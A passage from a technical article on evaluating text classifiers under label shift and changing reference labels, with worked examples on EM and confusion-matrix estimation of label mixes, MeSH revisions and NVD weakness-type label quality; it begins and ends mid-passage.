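The next year the mix is 40%, 30% and 30%. With the same three recalls, accuracy falls to 0.77. If the office measures 0.72 instead, the new mix explains 10.5 points of the 15.5-point fall, and lower recall explains the other 5.

This division weights the changes in recall by the new mix. The office could equally well weight them by the old mix, which may give quite a different answer, depending on which label's recall fell. All three cases below end at an accuracy of 0.72.

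| What happened to recall | New-mix weights: due to mix / recall | Old-mix weights: due to mix / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Every label lost 5 points | 10.5 / 5.0 | 10.5 / 5.0 |
| Consulting fell from 50% to 33% | 10.5 / 5.0 | 13.8 / 1.7 |
| Stationery fell from 95% to 82.5% | 10.5 / 5.0 | 6.8 / 8.8 |

Either set of weights is acceptable. New-mix weights measure how much accuracy the office would regain today if it restored the old recalls, which is usually what someone deciding whether to retrain wants to know. A report should state which weights it uses, or give results under both.

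The formula also limits how far a new label mix can lower accuracy. Under pure label shift, accuracy can never drop below the lowest recall of any label, as Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) point out in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. The lowest recall here is 50%, so an accuracy of 45% would prove that recall had fallen for at least one label.

### Why precision moves and recall does not

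Under label shift, a fixed classifier makes the same errors on each label's texts at the same rates. Imagine that an online shop's classifier flags 80% of complaints and 5% of all other messages. Its recall for complaints is 80% however many complaints arrive. Its precision depends heavily on their number:

| | Complaints are 10% of messages | Complaints are 40% of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages flagged | 12.5% | 35% |
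| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 64% | 91% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 89% |

F1 and macro-F1 depend on precision, so they also change with the label mix. The unweighted average of the labels' recalls doesn't, so it is a better measure of whether the classifier itself has deteriorated.

### Evidence on which part is larger

Stepanova and Ross (2023), in *Temporal Generalizability in Multimodal Misinformation Detection*, tried to separate the effect of a changed label mix from that of changed content. They used r/Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts from 2008 to 2019, each with a title and an image. One version of the task has two labels, true and fake, and the other divides the fake posts into five kinds. They trained on posts up to May 2017 and tested on five later periods. They then repeated the tests on subsamples with the same label mix in every period, so that only changes in content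 could affect the score.

| Test period | Two labels, actual mix | Two labels, fixed mix | Six labels, actual mix | Six labels, fixed mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2017–Apr 2018 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| May–Sep 2018 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Sep 2018–Feb 2019 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Feb–Jul 2019 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Jul–Nov 2019 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

With two labels, accuracy fell by 42 points from the first period to the last, while the share of fake posts fell from 76% to 31%. With the label mix held fixed, accuracy fell by 18 points. Changed content therefore seems to account for a little under half of the drop, though a different fixed mix would give a different figure. With six labels, accuracy fell by 18 points on the actual mix but rose slightly on a fixed mix, and Stepanova and Ross attribute the drop mostly to the changed mix. However,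 the six-label classifier got only 20% of the fixed-mix posts right in the first period, so its accuracy had little room to fall when the content changed.

They conclude that changed content affects recall more than changed class shares do, and that class shares mainly affect precision. As they explain, much of this follows from arithmetic. If a label becomes twice as common and its texts remain similar to the earlier ones, its true positives and false negatives both double, and recall stays the same. Its false positives come from texts with other labels, so they don't double too, and precision changes.

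Recall for a label can fall because the mix of items within that label has changed. In r/Fakeddit, every post takes its label from the forum where it appeared. On a random split, the six-label classifier recognised 94% of the posts from a forum for uplifting news but only 65% of those from a picture forum, and both forums count as true. If the picture forum supplied a larger share of the true posts, recall for true posts would fall even if the kinds of posts in each forum stayed the same. The same could happen to a top-level purchase code that covers hundreds of different products.

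Recall also fell sharply in a more recent study of EU laws, in which Liu, Han and Huang (2026) trained classifiers on older documents and tested them on newer ones (*Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*).

| Collection | Precision, older → newer | Recall, older → newer |
|---|---|---|
| EU laws, 21 broad labels | 86.1 → 79.7 | 80.4 → 56.9 |
| Computer science abstracts, 30 labels | 66.7 → 52.1 | 58.5 → 40.2 |
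| Hospital discharge summaries, 50 labels | 66.8 → 58.8 | 51.9 → 44.1 |

For the laws, recall fell by more than 23 points and precision by about six. A model trained on newer laws reached a recall of 85.3%, so the newer laws weren't harder in themselves. This suggests that changes in the texts caused the drop, but it isn't conclusive, because an average recall that gives common labels more weight also changes with the label mix. Liu and colleagues found older laws similar to the newer ones, replaced terms in them with synonyms and updated the model on the result. Recall rose to 69.5%, which is better evidence and suggests that changes in vocabulary caused part of the loss.

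These results don't support a general rule about which part is larger. Anyone with labelled entries from two periods can calculate which is larger for their own catalogue, using only the number of entries and the recall for each label in each period.

### Correcting the scores when the new mix is known

Bayes' rule gives the correction if the label mix has changed but the texts under each label have not. It is easiest to apply to odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Suppose the shop's classifier was trained when 10% of messages were complaints, and complaints now make up 40%. The classifier gives a message a probability of 0.40 of being a complaint.

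1. The old score in odds is 0.40 / 0.60 = 2/3.
2. The odds that any message is a complaint have risen from 10/90 to 40/60, which is a factor of 6.
3. The corrected odds are 2/3 × 6 = 4, which is a probability of 4/5, or 0.80.

The classifier used to label this message as something else and should now label it as a complaint. Multiplying each label's predicted probability by p_new(y)/p_old(y) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, as in the masks example, gives the same result and works for any number of labels.

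With two labels, the correction keeps the messages in the same order and only moves the score at which the label switches. Here, every message with an old score above 1/7, or about 0.14, is labelled a complaint. The correction therefore does nothing for a classifier whose scores are all far from that point. In the best case it helps a good deal. Latinne and colleagues (2001), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, report a 5.8% increase in the classification rate when they corrected a logistic regression model that labelled maps from remote-sensing data. They had to estimate the new mix, as most people running a catalogue would.

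### Estimating the new mix from a confusion matrix

The obvious way to estimate the share of complaints is to count the flagged messages. As the table above shows, that gives 12.5% when the true share is 10%, and 35% when it is 40%. The count is wrong in a predictable way, however, so one can work backwards from it. Let q be the unknown share of complaints. If the classifier flags 35% of this month's messages, then

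0.80 · q + 0.05 · (1 − q) = 0.35

q = (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.40

Epidemiologists used this idea in the 1960s to correct the results of screening tests. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed it for modern classifiers with any number of labels. They use a confusion matrix C, a table whose cell (i, j) holds the share of validation entries that have label j and that the classifier assigned to label i. If μ lists the share of new entries that the classifier assigns to each label, and w lists the ratios p_new(y)/p_old(y), then

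μ = C · w, so w = C⁻¹ · μ

Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true ratios as the samples grow, on three conditions:

- The texts under each label have stayed alike.
- Every label in the new entries also occurs in the old ones.
- The matrix has an inverse, which roughly means that the classifier's pattern of answers for one label isn't a blend of its patterns for the others.

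The classifier can be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated, which is the method's main attraction.

A weak classifier makes the estimate very imprecise, though. With 1,000 new messages, the standard error of the flagged share is about 1.5 percentage points, and dividing by 0.80 − 0.05 gives 2 points for q. If the classifier flagged 30% of complaints and 20% of other messages, the divisor would be only 0.10, and the standard error of q would be 13.5 points. A small divisor also magnifies errors in the matrix, a limitation that *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) also notes. If the office believed that the weak classifier flagged 22% of other messages instead of 20%, it would estimate the share of complaints at 25% when the true share was 40%.

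The calculation can return a negative ratio for uncommon labels. Lipton and colleagues set these ratios to zero. A later variant, RLLS, adds a penalty that pulls all the ratios towards 1, so it estimates a large shift only if the data clearly support one.

By the same reasoning, if the three conditions hold, the label mix has changed if and only if the mix of predictions has changed. An office can therefore use an ordinary statistical test to compare this month's predictions with those on its validation set, and correct the scores only if the test finds a difference. Lipton and colleagues recommend this for catalogues whose mix changes only occasionally, because correcting for a shift that hasn't happened may make the classifier worse.

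### The EM algorithm

The confusion matrix in its basic form treats a message scored 0.51 in the same way as one scored 0.99. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the scores themselves. Their method is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between guessing the unknown labels and updating the mix:

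1. Start by assuming that the new mix is the same as the old one.
2. Correct every new entry's scores by Bayes' rule, using the current guess of the mix.
3. Average the corrected scores over all new entries. This average is the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

To follow this by hand, suppose the shop's classifier gives only two scores. When 10% of messages were complaints, 64% of the flagged messages and 2.3% of the others really were complaints, so these are the calibrated scores. This month it flags 35% of messages. In the first round the scores need no correction, and their average is

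0.35 × 0.64 + 0.65 × 0.023 ≈ 0.239

The guess rises from 10% to 23.9%, which gives corrected scores of 0.83 for flagged messages and 0.06 for the rest. The average over all messages, 33.2%, becomes the next guess. The guesses after that are 37.3%, 38.9% and 39.5%, and they settle at 40%, which matches the confusion matrix estimate. By then the two scores are 0.91 and 0.12. No message's score has crossed 0.5, so accuracy stays at 89% even though the estimate of the mix is exactly right.

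*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proves that the algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The algorithm maximises the likelihood of the new entries, which has no separate lower peaks as the label mix varies. Each round takes little computation because it uses only the scores, not the texts.

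### Why EM needs calibrated scores

EM treats the classifier's scores as accurate probabilities. Suppose the same classifier gave flagged messages a score of 0.50 and others 0.05, instead of 0.64 and 0.023. On the old messages these scores average 10.6%, close to the true 10%, so a quick check of the average would not reveal a problem. But EM would estimate the share of complaints at 58% instead of 40%. The scores understate how strongly a flag indicates a complaint, so it takes a higher share of complaints to account for all the flags.

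Neural networks often give badly calibrated scores, and Alexandari and colleagues found that temperature scaling, the most popular repair, isn't enough. It divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, chosen on validation data, which makes every probability more or less extreme. It can't correct a label's probabilities when they are too high or too low on average. In the example, it would leave the 0.50 unchanged, because a probability of 0.50 corresponds to a raw score of zero, which stays zero when divided. Bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds a constant for each label, which is enough to turn 0.50 and 0.05 into 0.64 and 0.023.

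Alexandari and colleagues also advise estimating the old mix from the average calibrated scores on validation data instead of the label counts. EM then returns the old mix if nothing has changed. On its own, this would lower the estimate in the example only from 58% to 54%. In their experiments on handwritten digits, photographs and eye scans, EM with bias-corrected scores gave the best results, ahead of the plain confusion-matrix method and RLLS.

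*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that EM finds the true label mix, given enough data, if the confusion matrix has an inverse and the scores are calibrated in a strict sense. Among entries that receive the same full list of probabilities, each label must occur as often as its probability implies. Calibrating only the top score, or each label's scores separately, isn't enough. In a two-class example, the error is proportional to both the size of the shift and the miscalibration, so poorly calibrated scores do the most damage when the shift is large and a correction is most needed.

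They also show that the confusion-matrix method is roughly EM with scores calibrated by the confusion matrix, which explains why both gave 40% for the shop. EM does better with finer scores because it uses information that is lost in the matrix. Its mean squared error was two to ten times lower in their experiments, depending on the size of the shift.

### Three problems that reduce to one another

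An office might hope to avoid all this by asking an easier question, such as how accurate the classifier is on the new entries. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that this question isn't easier. For two labels, anyone with a perfect method for one of three tasks (calibrating scores on new entries, estimating the label mix and predicting accuracy) could use it to do the other two. The proof goes round in a circle:

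- **From calibration to the mix:** average the calibrated scores.
- **From the mix to calibration:** group the entries that have the same raw score and estimate the share of complaints in each group. That share is the calibrated score.
- **From calibration to accuracy:** calibrate the flagged and unflagged entries separately, then add up the probability that each prediction is right.
- **From accuracy to the mix:** find the accuracy on flagged and unflagged entries separately. The first gives the complaints that the classifier caught, and the errors among the second are those it missed.

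In the shop's case, 91.4% of the flagged messages are complaints, and these make up 32% of all messages. The classifier is right about 87.7% of the unflagged messages, so the complaints it missed make up another 8% of all messages. In total, 40% of all messages are complaints.

The proof assumes perfect methods that work on any subset of the entries, and no real method does. It is still useful as a warning that any tool for predicting accuracy on unlabelled entries must rely on assumptions about the shift as strong as those behind an estimate of the label mix.

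Moreo's experiments show how much depends on these assumptions. In one set, he trained language models on reviews from one website and tested them on mixtures that included reviews from another. The texts changed, but the shares of positive and negative reviews stayed equal. Every version of EM did poorly compared with the other methods, and one failed badly because the calibration step before it produced unsuitable scores. In another set, he changed only the label mix, using numerical tables instead of text. EM was among the better methods with logistic regression. With naive Bayes, whose scores are known to be badly calibrated, EM and nearly every other method failed on one of the ten collections. This matters for purchase lines because, of the three methods compared above, naive Bayes was the most accurate on Gupta's California data.

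### Updating the mix one entry at a time

Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative to EM that needs less from the scores. Their incremental prior update, LEIP, works as follows:

1. Take the most confident predictions and treat them as correct. The share to take equals the lowest recall of any label on the validation set.
2. Count the labels among them to get a first estimate of the mix.
3. Go through the remaining entries from most to least confident. Correct each one's scores with the current estimate, add its top label to the count and update the estimate.
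4. Use the final estimate to correct the scores of all entries, and count their top labels once more.

The method uses only the top label of each entry, so somewhat wrong probabilities do no harm as long as the right label still comes first. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two collections of images with ten labels each. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated ratios, multiplied by 1,000, for small photographs with a very strong shift and 2,500 validation images. Simply counting the predictions gave an error of 50.1 on this scale.

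| Calibration | RLLS (confusion matrix) | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.0 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Vector scaling | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Vector scaling adjusts both the scale and the constant for each label. LEIP had a lower error than EM in every row, but calibration made a much bigger difference than the choice between them. Without good calibration, the confusion matrix was the safest option. On the other collection, of handwritten digits, LEIP did slightly worse than EM under the strongest shift when the scores were uncalibrated or had only temperature scaling, so the paper's description of LEIP as consistently better isn't quite right.

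LEIP also assumes that the classifier is accurate, and many catalogue classifiers aren't. Because it counts whole labels, it misses the complaints among the unflagged messages. It would estimate the shop's share of complaints at 35%, the same as the naive count, while EM gives the correct 40%.

When Zhang and colleagues used the estimated label mixes to correct the predictions, accuracy hardly changed except under the strongest shift, where it rose slightly. Average recall over all labels dropped considerably in that case, because the corrected classifier assigned the labels that had become rare even less often. The correction could therefore leave a library that cares about rare subjects worse off. An office that wants totals by category may still gain a lot from a good estimate of the mix, since it can report the estimate directly.

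### When the texts change too

All these methods fail if the texts under a label change along with the label mix. Suppose complaints have risen to 40% of messages, but many concern a new app and use unfamiliar words, so the classifier flags only 60% of them. It then flags 27% of all messages, and the confusion-matrix formula puts the share of complaints at (0.27 − 0.05)/0.75, or about 29%, with no sign in the calculation that this is wrong.

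Whether label shift is a reasonable assumption depends partly on how the entries are created. Lipton and colleagues argue that it suits cases where the label causes the text, as a disease causes symptoms. Vulnerability types fit this pattern fairly well, because a software flaw exists before anyone describes it. Library subject terms fit less well, because someone chooses them after reading the text. Lipton and colleagues also warn that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds if a third factor affects both the labels and the texts. In the vulnerability catalogue, an entry's publisher is such a factor. Estimating the label mix separately for each publisher would probably help, if each has enough entries.

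Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that needs no new labels. It weights the old entries by the estimated ratios, so that they have the estimated new mix, and compares their texts with the new ones. If only the mix has changed, the two collections should differ only by sampling error. In the app example they would differ by more, because no reweighting of old complaints makes the app's name appear as often as it does now. But the check can't detect concept shift that leaves the texts unchanged, because it doesn't use new labels.

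Labelling a small random sample is more reliable. A sample of 200 messages would include about 80 complaints, enough that a drop in recall from 80% to 60% would be more than four standard errors. The same sample would estimate the share of complaints with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, without any assumption about the texts. For a catalogue with a few common labels, an afternoon spent labelling may well be more useful than any of the algorithms.

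### When labels are too rare or too new

A confusion matrix for k labels has k² cells. The 13,399 detailed codes in the California purchase orders would need about 180 million cells, but there are only 343,484 purchase lines to fill them. If the classifier never predicts some code, one row of the matrix contains only zeros and the matrix has no inverse. Even with a perfect classifier, the error bound that Lipton and colleagues derive gets worse as the rarest label gets rarer.

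This failure is easy to spot in advance. The office can count the validation examples for each label and list the labels that the classifier never assigns. It can also compute the smallest singular value of the matrix, which is close to zero when the classifier can't tell some labels apart. Lipton and colleagues make no correction if this value is below a chosen threshold. The office can also resample the validation entries a few hundred times and estimate the mix from each sample. If a label's estimated share jumps from 1% to 6% between samples, the estimate is too unstable to rely on.

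Two partial remedies are to fill the matrix with average scores instead of top labels, and to merge labels. Average scores can help because a label that never comes first may still score higher on its own entries than on others. UNSPSC has 56 codes at its highest level, so merging to that level gives a matrix of 3,136 cells, which the California data can fill much better. But the mix of texts under a merged label stays the same only if the labels within it keep their relative proportions, and the office may be making the correction because proportions have changed. Treating each label in a multi-label catalogue as a separate yes-or-no question causes the same problem, because the "no" group is a mixture of everything else.

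New labels break the second condition, that every label in the new data must also occur in the old. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) requires this too. Suppose complaints are still 10% of messages, but another 20% of messages are now of a new kind, and the classifier flags half of those as complaints. It then flags 21.5% of all messages, and the formula estimates that 22% are complaints. The shop would wrongly conclude that the share of complaints had more than doubled.

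For formal additions, such as the 16 weakness types that MITRE added in one release, the first thing to check is the published label list. Unannounced topics are harder to find. Liu and colleagues identify unfamiliar documents using three signals that could also help here: low confidence in every label, a representation far from those of the training texts, and many specialist terms that were rare or absent in training. A sudden rise in entries with these signals doesn't prove that a new label is needed, since new wording for an old label can produce much the same signals, but the office can use them to decide which entries a person should read first.

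An office with a few years of labelled entries can test the whole procedure before using it. It can hide the labels of the latest complete year, estimate that year's label mix from the texts alone, correct the scores and compare the results with the real labels. If the estimated mix is no closer to the real one than the previous year's mix, or if recall drops on labels that matter, the office should leave the scores uncorrected and label new entries instead.

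## When the categories or the reference labels change

Accuracy, precision and recall all treat the reference label as correct. But over the years, a catalogue's owner revises its list of categories, and the people who assign the labels change, disagree and make mistakes. Any of these can raise or lower a classifier's score even when its predictions stay the same.

### What a revision does to old test entries

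The US National Library of Medicine revises MeSH, its list of subject headings for biomedical articles, every year. For 2026 it changed 42 headings, according to a list from the National Library of Medicine (2026). "Conscious Sedation" became "Procedural Sedation", for example, and the library deleted "Dietary Patterns" in favour of "Diet". The effect on a test set depends on the kind of revision:

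| Revision | Effect on entries labelled before it |
|---|---|
| Category renamed | None, if the scoring program compares codes instead of names |
| Categories merged | The old codes map to the new one, and accuracy may rise because confusing them is no longer a mistake |
| Category retired | The old label is invalid until someone chooses a replacement |
| Category added | Entries that belong in it still carry another label, or none |
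| Category split | The old label leaves open which of the new ones applies |
| Category redefined | The old label is still valid but may now be wrong |

A redefinition is the hardest change to notice because the code is the same in both versions of the list. Replacing a retired category can also change the meaning of a label. An older National Library of Medicine overview of yearly MeSH changes includes deleted headings whose replacement is "not equivalent in meaning". Substituting the new headings gives every old article a valid heading, but not necessarily the one an indexer would choose today.

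Whether a catalogue's owner updates old entries also matters. NLM Technical Bulletin's *MeSH and PubMed Baseline Release Scheduled for January 2026* (2025) announces that existing article records will be updated to the 2026 headings. Yet MSK Library, which serves a New York cancer centre, says the National Library of Medicine (NLM) doesn't usually re-index old articles. NLM probably updates replaced headings automatically but doesn't reread old articles to check whether new headings apply. If so, a classifier that correctly gives an old article a new heading will be marked wrong.

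Developers need a table of replacements to convert old labels. The National Library of Medicine's *MeSH 2025 Update* lists the terms that replace deleted ones and the single headings that replace heading and subheading combinations. Among purchase codes, Gupta found some UNSPSC codes with only six digits, such as 401728, which is short for 40172800. A program that adds the missing zeros at the front instead of the end produces 00401728, which is in a top-level category that doesn't exist.

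### One split category, scored three ways

In Google's product taxonomy, clothing has five levels but shoes have only two. Gross and colleagues grouped similar products automatically and found that "Shoes" could be divided into sneakers, boots and open shoes. Suppose a shop makes this change on 1 July and tests its classifier on 100 listings from each half of the year, with 40 sneakers, 10 boots, 10 open shoes and 40 shirts in each half. The classifier, which was trained on the old categories, labels 90% of each kind of shoe as "Shoes" and 90% of the shirts as "Shirts". It labels the remaining shoes as "Shirts" and the remaining shirts as "Shoes".

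The shop can score each listing against the category list in force on its date. Before July, the classifier is right about 54 shoes and 36 shirts, or 90%. From July on, "Shoes" is no longer a valid answer, so only the 36 shirts count as correct.

Alternatively, the shop can map everything to the new list. A simple code map has to replace "Shoes" with one of its three successors, presumably "Sneakers" as the most common. From July on, 36 sneakers and 36 shirts then count as correct, or 72%. The first half of the year still scores 90%, but only because the map has turned the boots and open shoes into "Sneakers" in both the predictions and the reference labels. If someone relabels the old shoes by hand, that half also scores 72%.

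The shop can also score at the coarser level, where every sneaker, boot and sandal is a shoe.

| Scoring method | January–June | July–December | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| List in force on the entry's date | 90% | 36% | 63% |
| New list, "Shoes" mapped to "Sneakers" | 90% | 72% | 81% |
| New list, old shoes relabelled by hand | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Coarser level | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The classifier has not aged, and the coarser score is the best evidence of this. The shop should use the 36% to decide whether the classifier is still usable, since most of the classifier's answers are no longer on the list. The whole-year figures of 63% and 81% are of little use because they depend on how many test entries predate the split. A code map is fine for renamed and merged categories, but when a category is split, at least a random sample of its entries needs relabelling.

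Scoring at a coarser level can change which entries are scored. In Gupta's Washington data, every line has a top-level code, but only 39.9% have one at the most detailed level. On the random split, naive Bayes scores 77.8% at the top level and 78.9% at the most detailed one. Finer codes are unlikely to be easier to predict, so the lines that have them are probably easier to classify than the rest. A fair comparison of two levels uses only the lines that have codes at both.

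A looser method also counts a prediction as correct if it is a parent or child of the reference label. Mosievskiy (2026), in *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, trained a language model to predict weakness types and tested it on 1,000 vulnerabilities from CTI-Bench, a public benchmark. Accuracy was 75.6% with exact matching and 86.5% when parents and children also counted. For CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write), exact accuracy was only 24.2%, mostly because the model predicted narrower types such as CWE-122 (heap-based buffer overflow). The benchmark takes its labels from the NVD, which uses a simplified list that leaves out CWE-122 and maps it to CWE-787 (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026, *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*).

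Accepting parent categories as matches avoids what seems a harsh penalty for models that are more specific than the list allows, but it also rewards vague predictions, since one broad type would match all of its children. Mosievskiy warns against comparing such scores with the exact scores of other models. Converting all predictions and reference labels to one fixed level avoids this problem.

### Labels for priority entries only

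On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every vulnerability. Dixit and colleagues list the three groups it has prioritised since then: vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, those in software used by the US federal government, and those in software that an executive order defines as critical. The others stay in the database, labelled "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". Enrichment means adding details such as severity scores.

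The reason, according to NIST's notice, is that the institute couldn't keep up with submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but this wasn't enough. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

The change also affects older entries. NIST moved its whole backlog from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer re-analyses every modified entry. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports that, when its data were collected, the NVD listed 94,568 of 332,207 entries (28%) as deferred and another 28,394 as awaiting analysis.

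A test set that uses only NIST's new labels therefore measures accuracy on priority entries. Suppose these make up 20% of new vulnerabilities, and a classifier is right about 80% of them but only 60% of the rest. The measured accuracy is 80%, while the accuracy on all entries is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 60% = 64%

The real difference could be smaller or reversed, and we can't tell which from NIST's labels. Giving more weight to the kinds of entry that NIST labels less often won't help, because most of them have hardly any labels to weight. Users can ask NIST to enrich a particular entry, but the requested entries are unlikely to be typical.

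Many of the remaining entries have a weakness type assigned by another organisation. According to the updates on NIST's *National Vulnerability Database* page, since 2024 the database has also displayed labels from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and from the organisations that issue the entries, each with its source. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses these labels wherever NIST's own are missing. This keeps far more entries in the test set, but most entries have a different labeller from April 2026. If accuracy falls after that date, the classifier may have got worse, or the new labellers may assign types differently.

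Nong and colleagues compared the labels in the database with the weakness type that best fitted the evidence, including the code. The two matched exactly for 83.5% of the entries issued by Wordfence, a WordPress security company, but for only 45.9% of GitHub's and 39.2% of those from the software company Red Hat. The rates differ partly because the organisations handle different kinds of flaw, some of which are easier to label. Still, a separate score for each source of labels is much more informative than a single combined score.

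As when the label mix changes, the most reliable solution is to label a small random sample, as long as one team labels all of it and it includes entries without priority. Two hundred entries would be enough to reveal a gap like the one between 80% and 64%.

The public data also arrive late, which is another reason to wait before freezing a test set. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that 71% of one group of recent entries had NVD data on the affected products on 10 September 2026, and 93% had it on 28 October. Weakness types may arrive just as unevenly. NIST's process could also change again. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST asked in August for advice on adding more AI and automation. If programs start to assign the reference labels, a test will partly measure how well one classifier agrees with another.

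### An audit of 15,556 vulnerability labels

In August 2026, Nong and colleagues published an audit of the NVD's weakness types. It covers 15,556 flaws in open-source software from 2017 to 2026, each with a public fix. Their program, CWEAgent, uses a language model to read the description, the security advisory, the fix and the faulty code, and then chooses the type whose definition fits best. They did not train it on the NVD's labels because it would have learned the mistakes it was meant to find. When its choice differed from the NVD's label, a second language model judged whether the NVD's label was defensible.

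| Result | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 49.70% |
| Overlapping categories, both defensible | 25.01% |
| NVD label a defensible alternative | 6.36% |
| NVD label inconsistent with the evidence | 3.63% |
| Error by CWEAgent, NVD label correct | 15.30% |

According to the audit, over 96% of the labels are correct or defensible, so the first figure is not the accuracy of the database. Some of the mismatches were unavoidable because CWEAgent chooses among the 842 types that MITRE allows for labelling, and more than 16% of the labels in the audit are types that MITRE discourages or prohibits. These include CWE-20, "Improper Input Validation", so none of the 461 entries with that label could match exactly.

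Two of the researchers checked the 564 inconsistent labels by hand and confirmed 434 as mistakes, or 2.8% of all entries. The audit will have missed other mistakes. In a separate test with 50 known mistakes, the second model detected 84%. The results may also not apply to commercial software, where outsiders can rarely see the code.

When a classifier is scored on exact matches, the overlapping labels matter more than the wrong ones. Dixit and colleagues' fine-tuned model failed to match the recorded weakness type for 29% of its test entries, and the audit suggests that many of those answers may have been acceptable.

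Wrong labels can also make a score too high. The most common mistake, 23.1% of those confirmed, was to record the consequence of a flaw instead of its cause. In one case, a program could reuse a number that its encryption method requires to be different every time, which let attackers recover a secret key. The NVD labelled the flaw as exposure of sensitive information. A classifier trained on descriptions and NVD labels could easily make the same mistake and be scored as correct.

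### False trends in accuracy

If the share of wrong reference labels changes from year to year, accuracy will appear to change even when the classifier performs equally well throughout. Let a be the share of entries that the classifier labels correctly and e the share of wrong reference labels. If the two kinds of error are unrelated and rarely produce the same wrong label, then

measured accuracy ≈ a × (1 − e)

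The audit by Nong and colleagues found that 0.99% of labels were inconsistent for 2017, 6.06% for 2019 and 3.09% for 2026. A classifier that was right 80% of the time in all three years would have measured accuracies of 79.2%, 75.2% and 77.5%. The four-point drop and partial recovery would be due entirely to the inconsistent labels. The pattern could be different if the classifier had learned the labellers' mistakes.

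Changes in how specific the labels are could create larger false trends. Exact agreement in the audit ranged from 43.7% to 53.8% across years, although some of that variation may come from CWEAgent or the mix of flaws.

Nong and colleagues conclude that label quality has declined, but their evidence is weak. Inconsistent labels were less common in 2017 and 2018, but since 2019 their share has varied between about 3% and 6% with no clear trend. The researchers also cite a rise in CWEAgent's own errors, where they had judged the NVD's label correct, from 10–13% of entries in 2017–2020 to 15–19% in 2022–2026. That rise suggests that newer flaws are harder for CWEAgent to classify, not that the NVD labels them less well.

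Relabelling a small sample from each year won't reliably reveal a false trend. With 200 entries a year and an accuracy of 80%, the difference in accuracy between two years has a standard error of four percentage points, as large as the false drop in the example. It is more efficient to review mainly the entries on which the classifier and the reference label disagree, with a smaller sample of the others to catch shared mistakes. The reviewers should not know which label came from the classifier.

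### Why agreed labels make an easier test

Some developers avoid doubtful labels by testing only on entries that two labellers labelled alike. Mosievskiy used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to assign a weakness type to 318,979 vulnerability descriptions. Claude's label exactly matched the NVD label for 73.1% of the 244,866 entries that already had one. The test set consists of 27,780 of these matching entries, and the fine-tuned RoBERTa model classifies 87.4% of them correctly. Its accuracy is only 75.6% on CTI-Bench, whose entries were not selected for agreement with Claude.

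Two labellers are most likely to agree when a description is clear, and clear descriptions are easy for a classifier too. Accuracy on all entries is a weighted average of accuracy on agreed and disputed ones. If the CTI-Bench entries had the same share of agreement, and the model did as well on the agreed ones as in the filtered test, its accuracy x on the disputed ones would follow from

0.731 × 87.4% + 0.269 × x = 75.6%

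which gives x ≈ 44%. This is only a rough estimate, but it shows how much difficulty the filter can remove.

Mosievskiy names the filter as the main reason for the gap. He also notes that accepting parents and children on CTI-Bench brings the score to 86.5%, close to the strict score of 87.4% on the filtered test. But the same leniency would raise the filtered test's score too, so differences in how specific the labels are probably don't account for almost the whole gap.

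The vulnerability audit contains a similar contrast. Before applying CWEAgent widely, Nong and colleagues tested it on 100 entries whose NVD labels two researchers both considered clearly right. It matched 85% of those labels exactly, compared with 49.70% of the labels in the audit itself.

Filtering is reasonable because it removes many wrong labels. Mosievskiy reviewed 100 random disagreements and judged Claude's label clearly better in 72 and the NVD's in 3, though he is not a specialist in weakness types and had already chosen to train on Claude's labels. But the disputed entries don't have to be left out. Someone can decide the right label for a random sample of them, and developers can then average the accuracies on agreed and disputed entries, weighting each by its group's share of the catalogue.

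### The highest accuracy that text allows

Sometimes labellers disagree because the text doesn't contain enough information. Gupta uses such conflicts to calculate a ceiling for any classifier that sees only the text. The classifier has to give the same answer every time it sees the same text, so if buyers recorded different codes for it, some of its answers will be wrong. The best it can do is to predict each text's most frequent code. Take five invented purchase lines:

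| Item text | Recorded code | Best single answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FILTER | Vehicle filters | Vehicle filters | Yes |
| FILTER | Vehicle filters | Vehicle filters | Yes |
| FILTER | Water filters | Vehicle filters | No |
| BLACK TONER | Printer toner | Printer toner | Yes |
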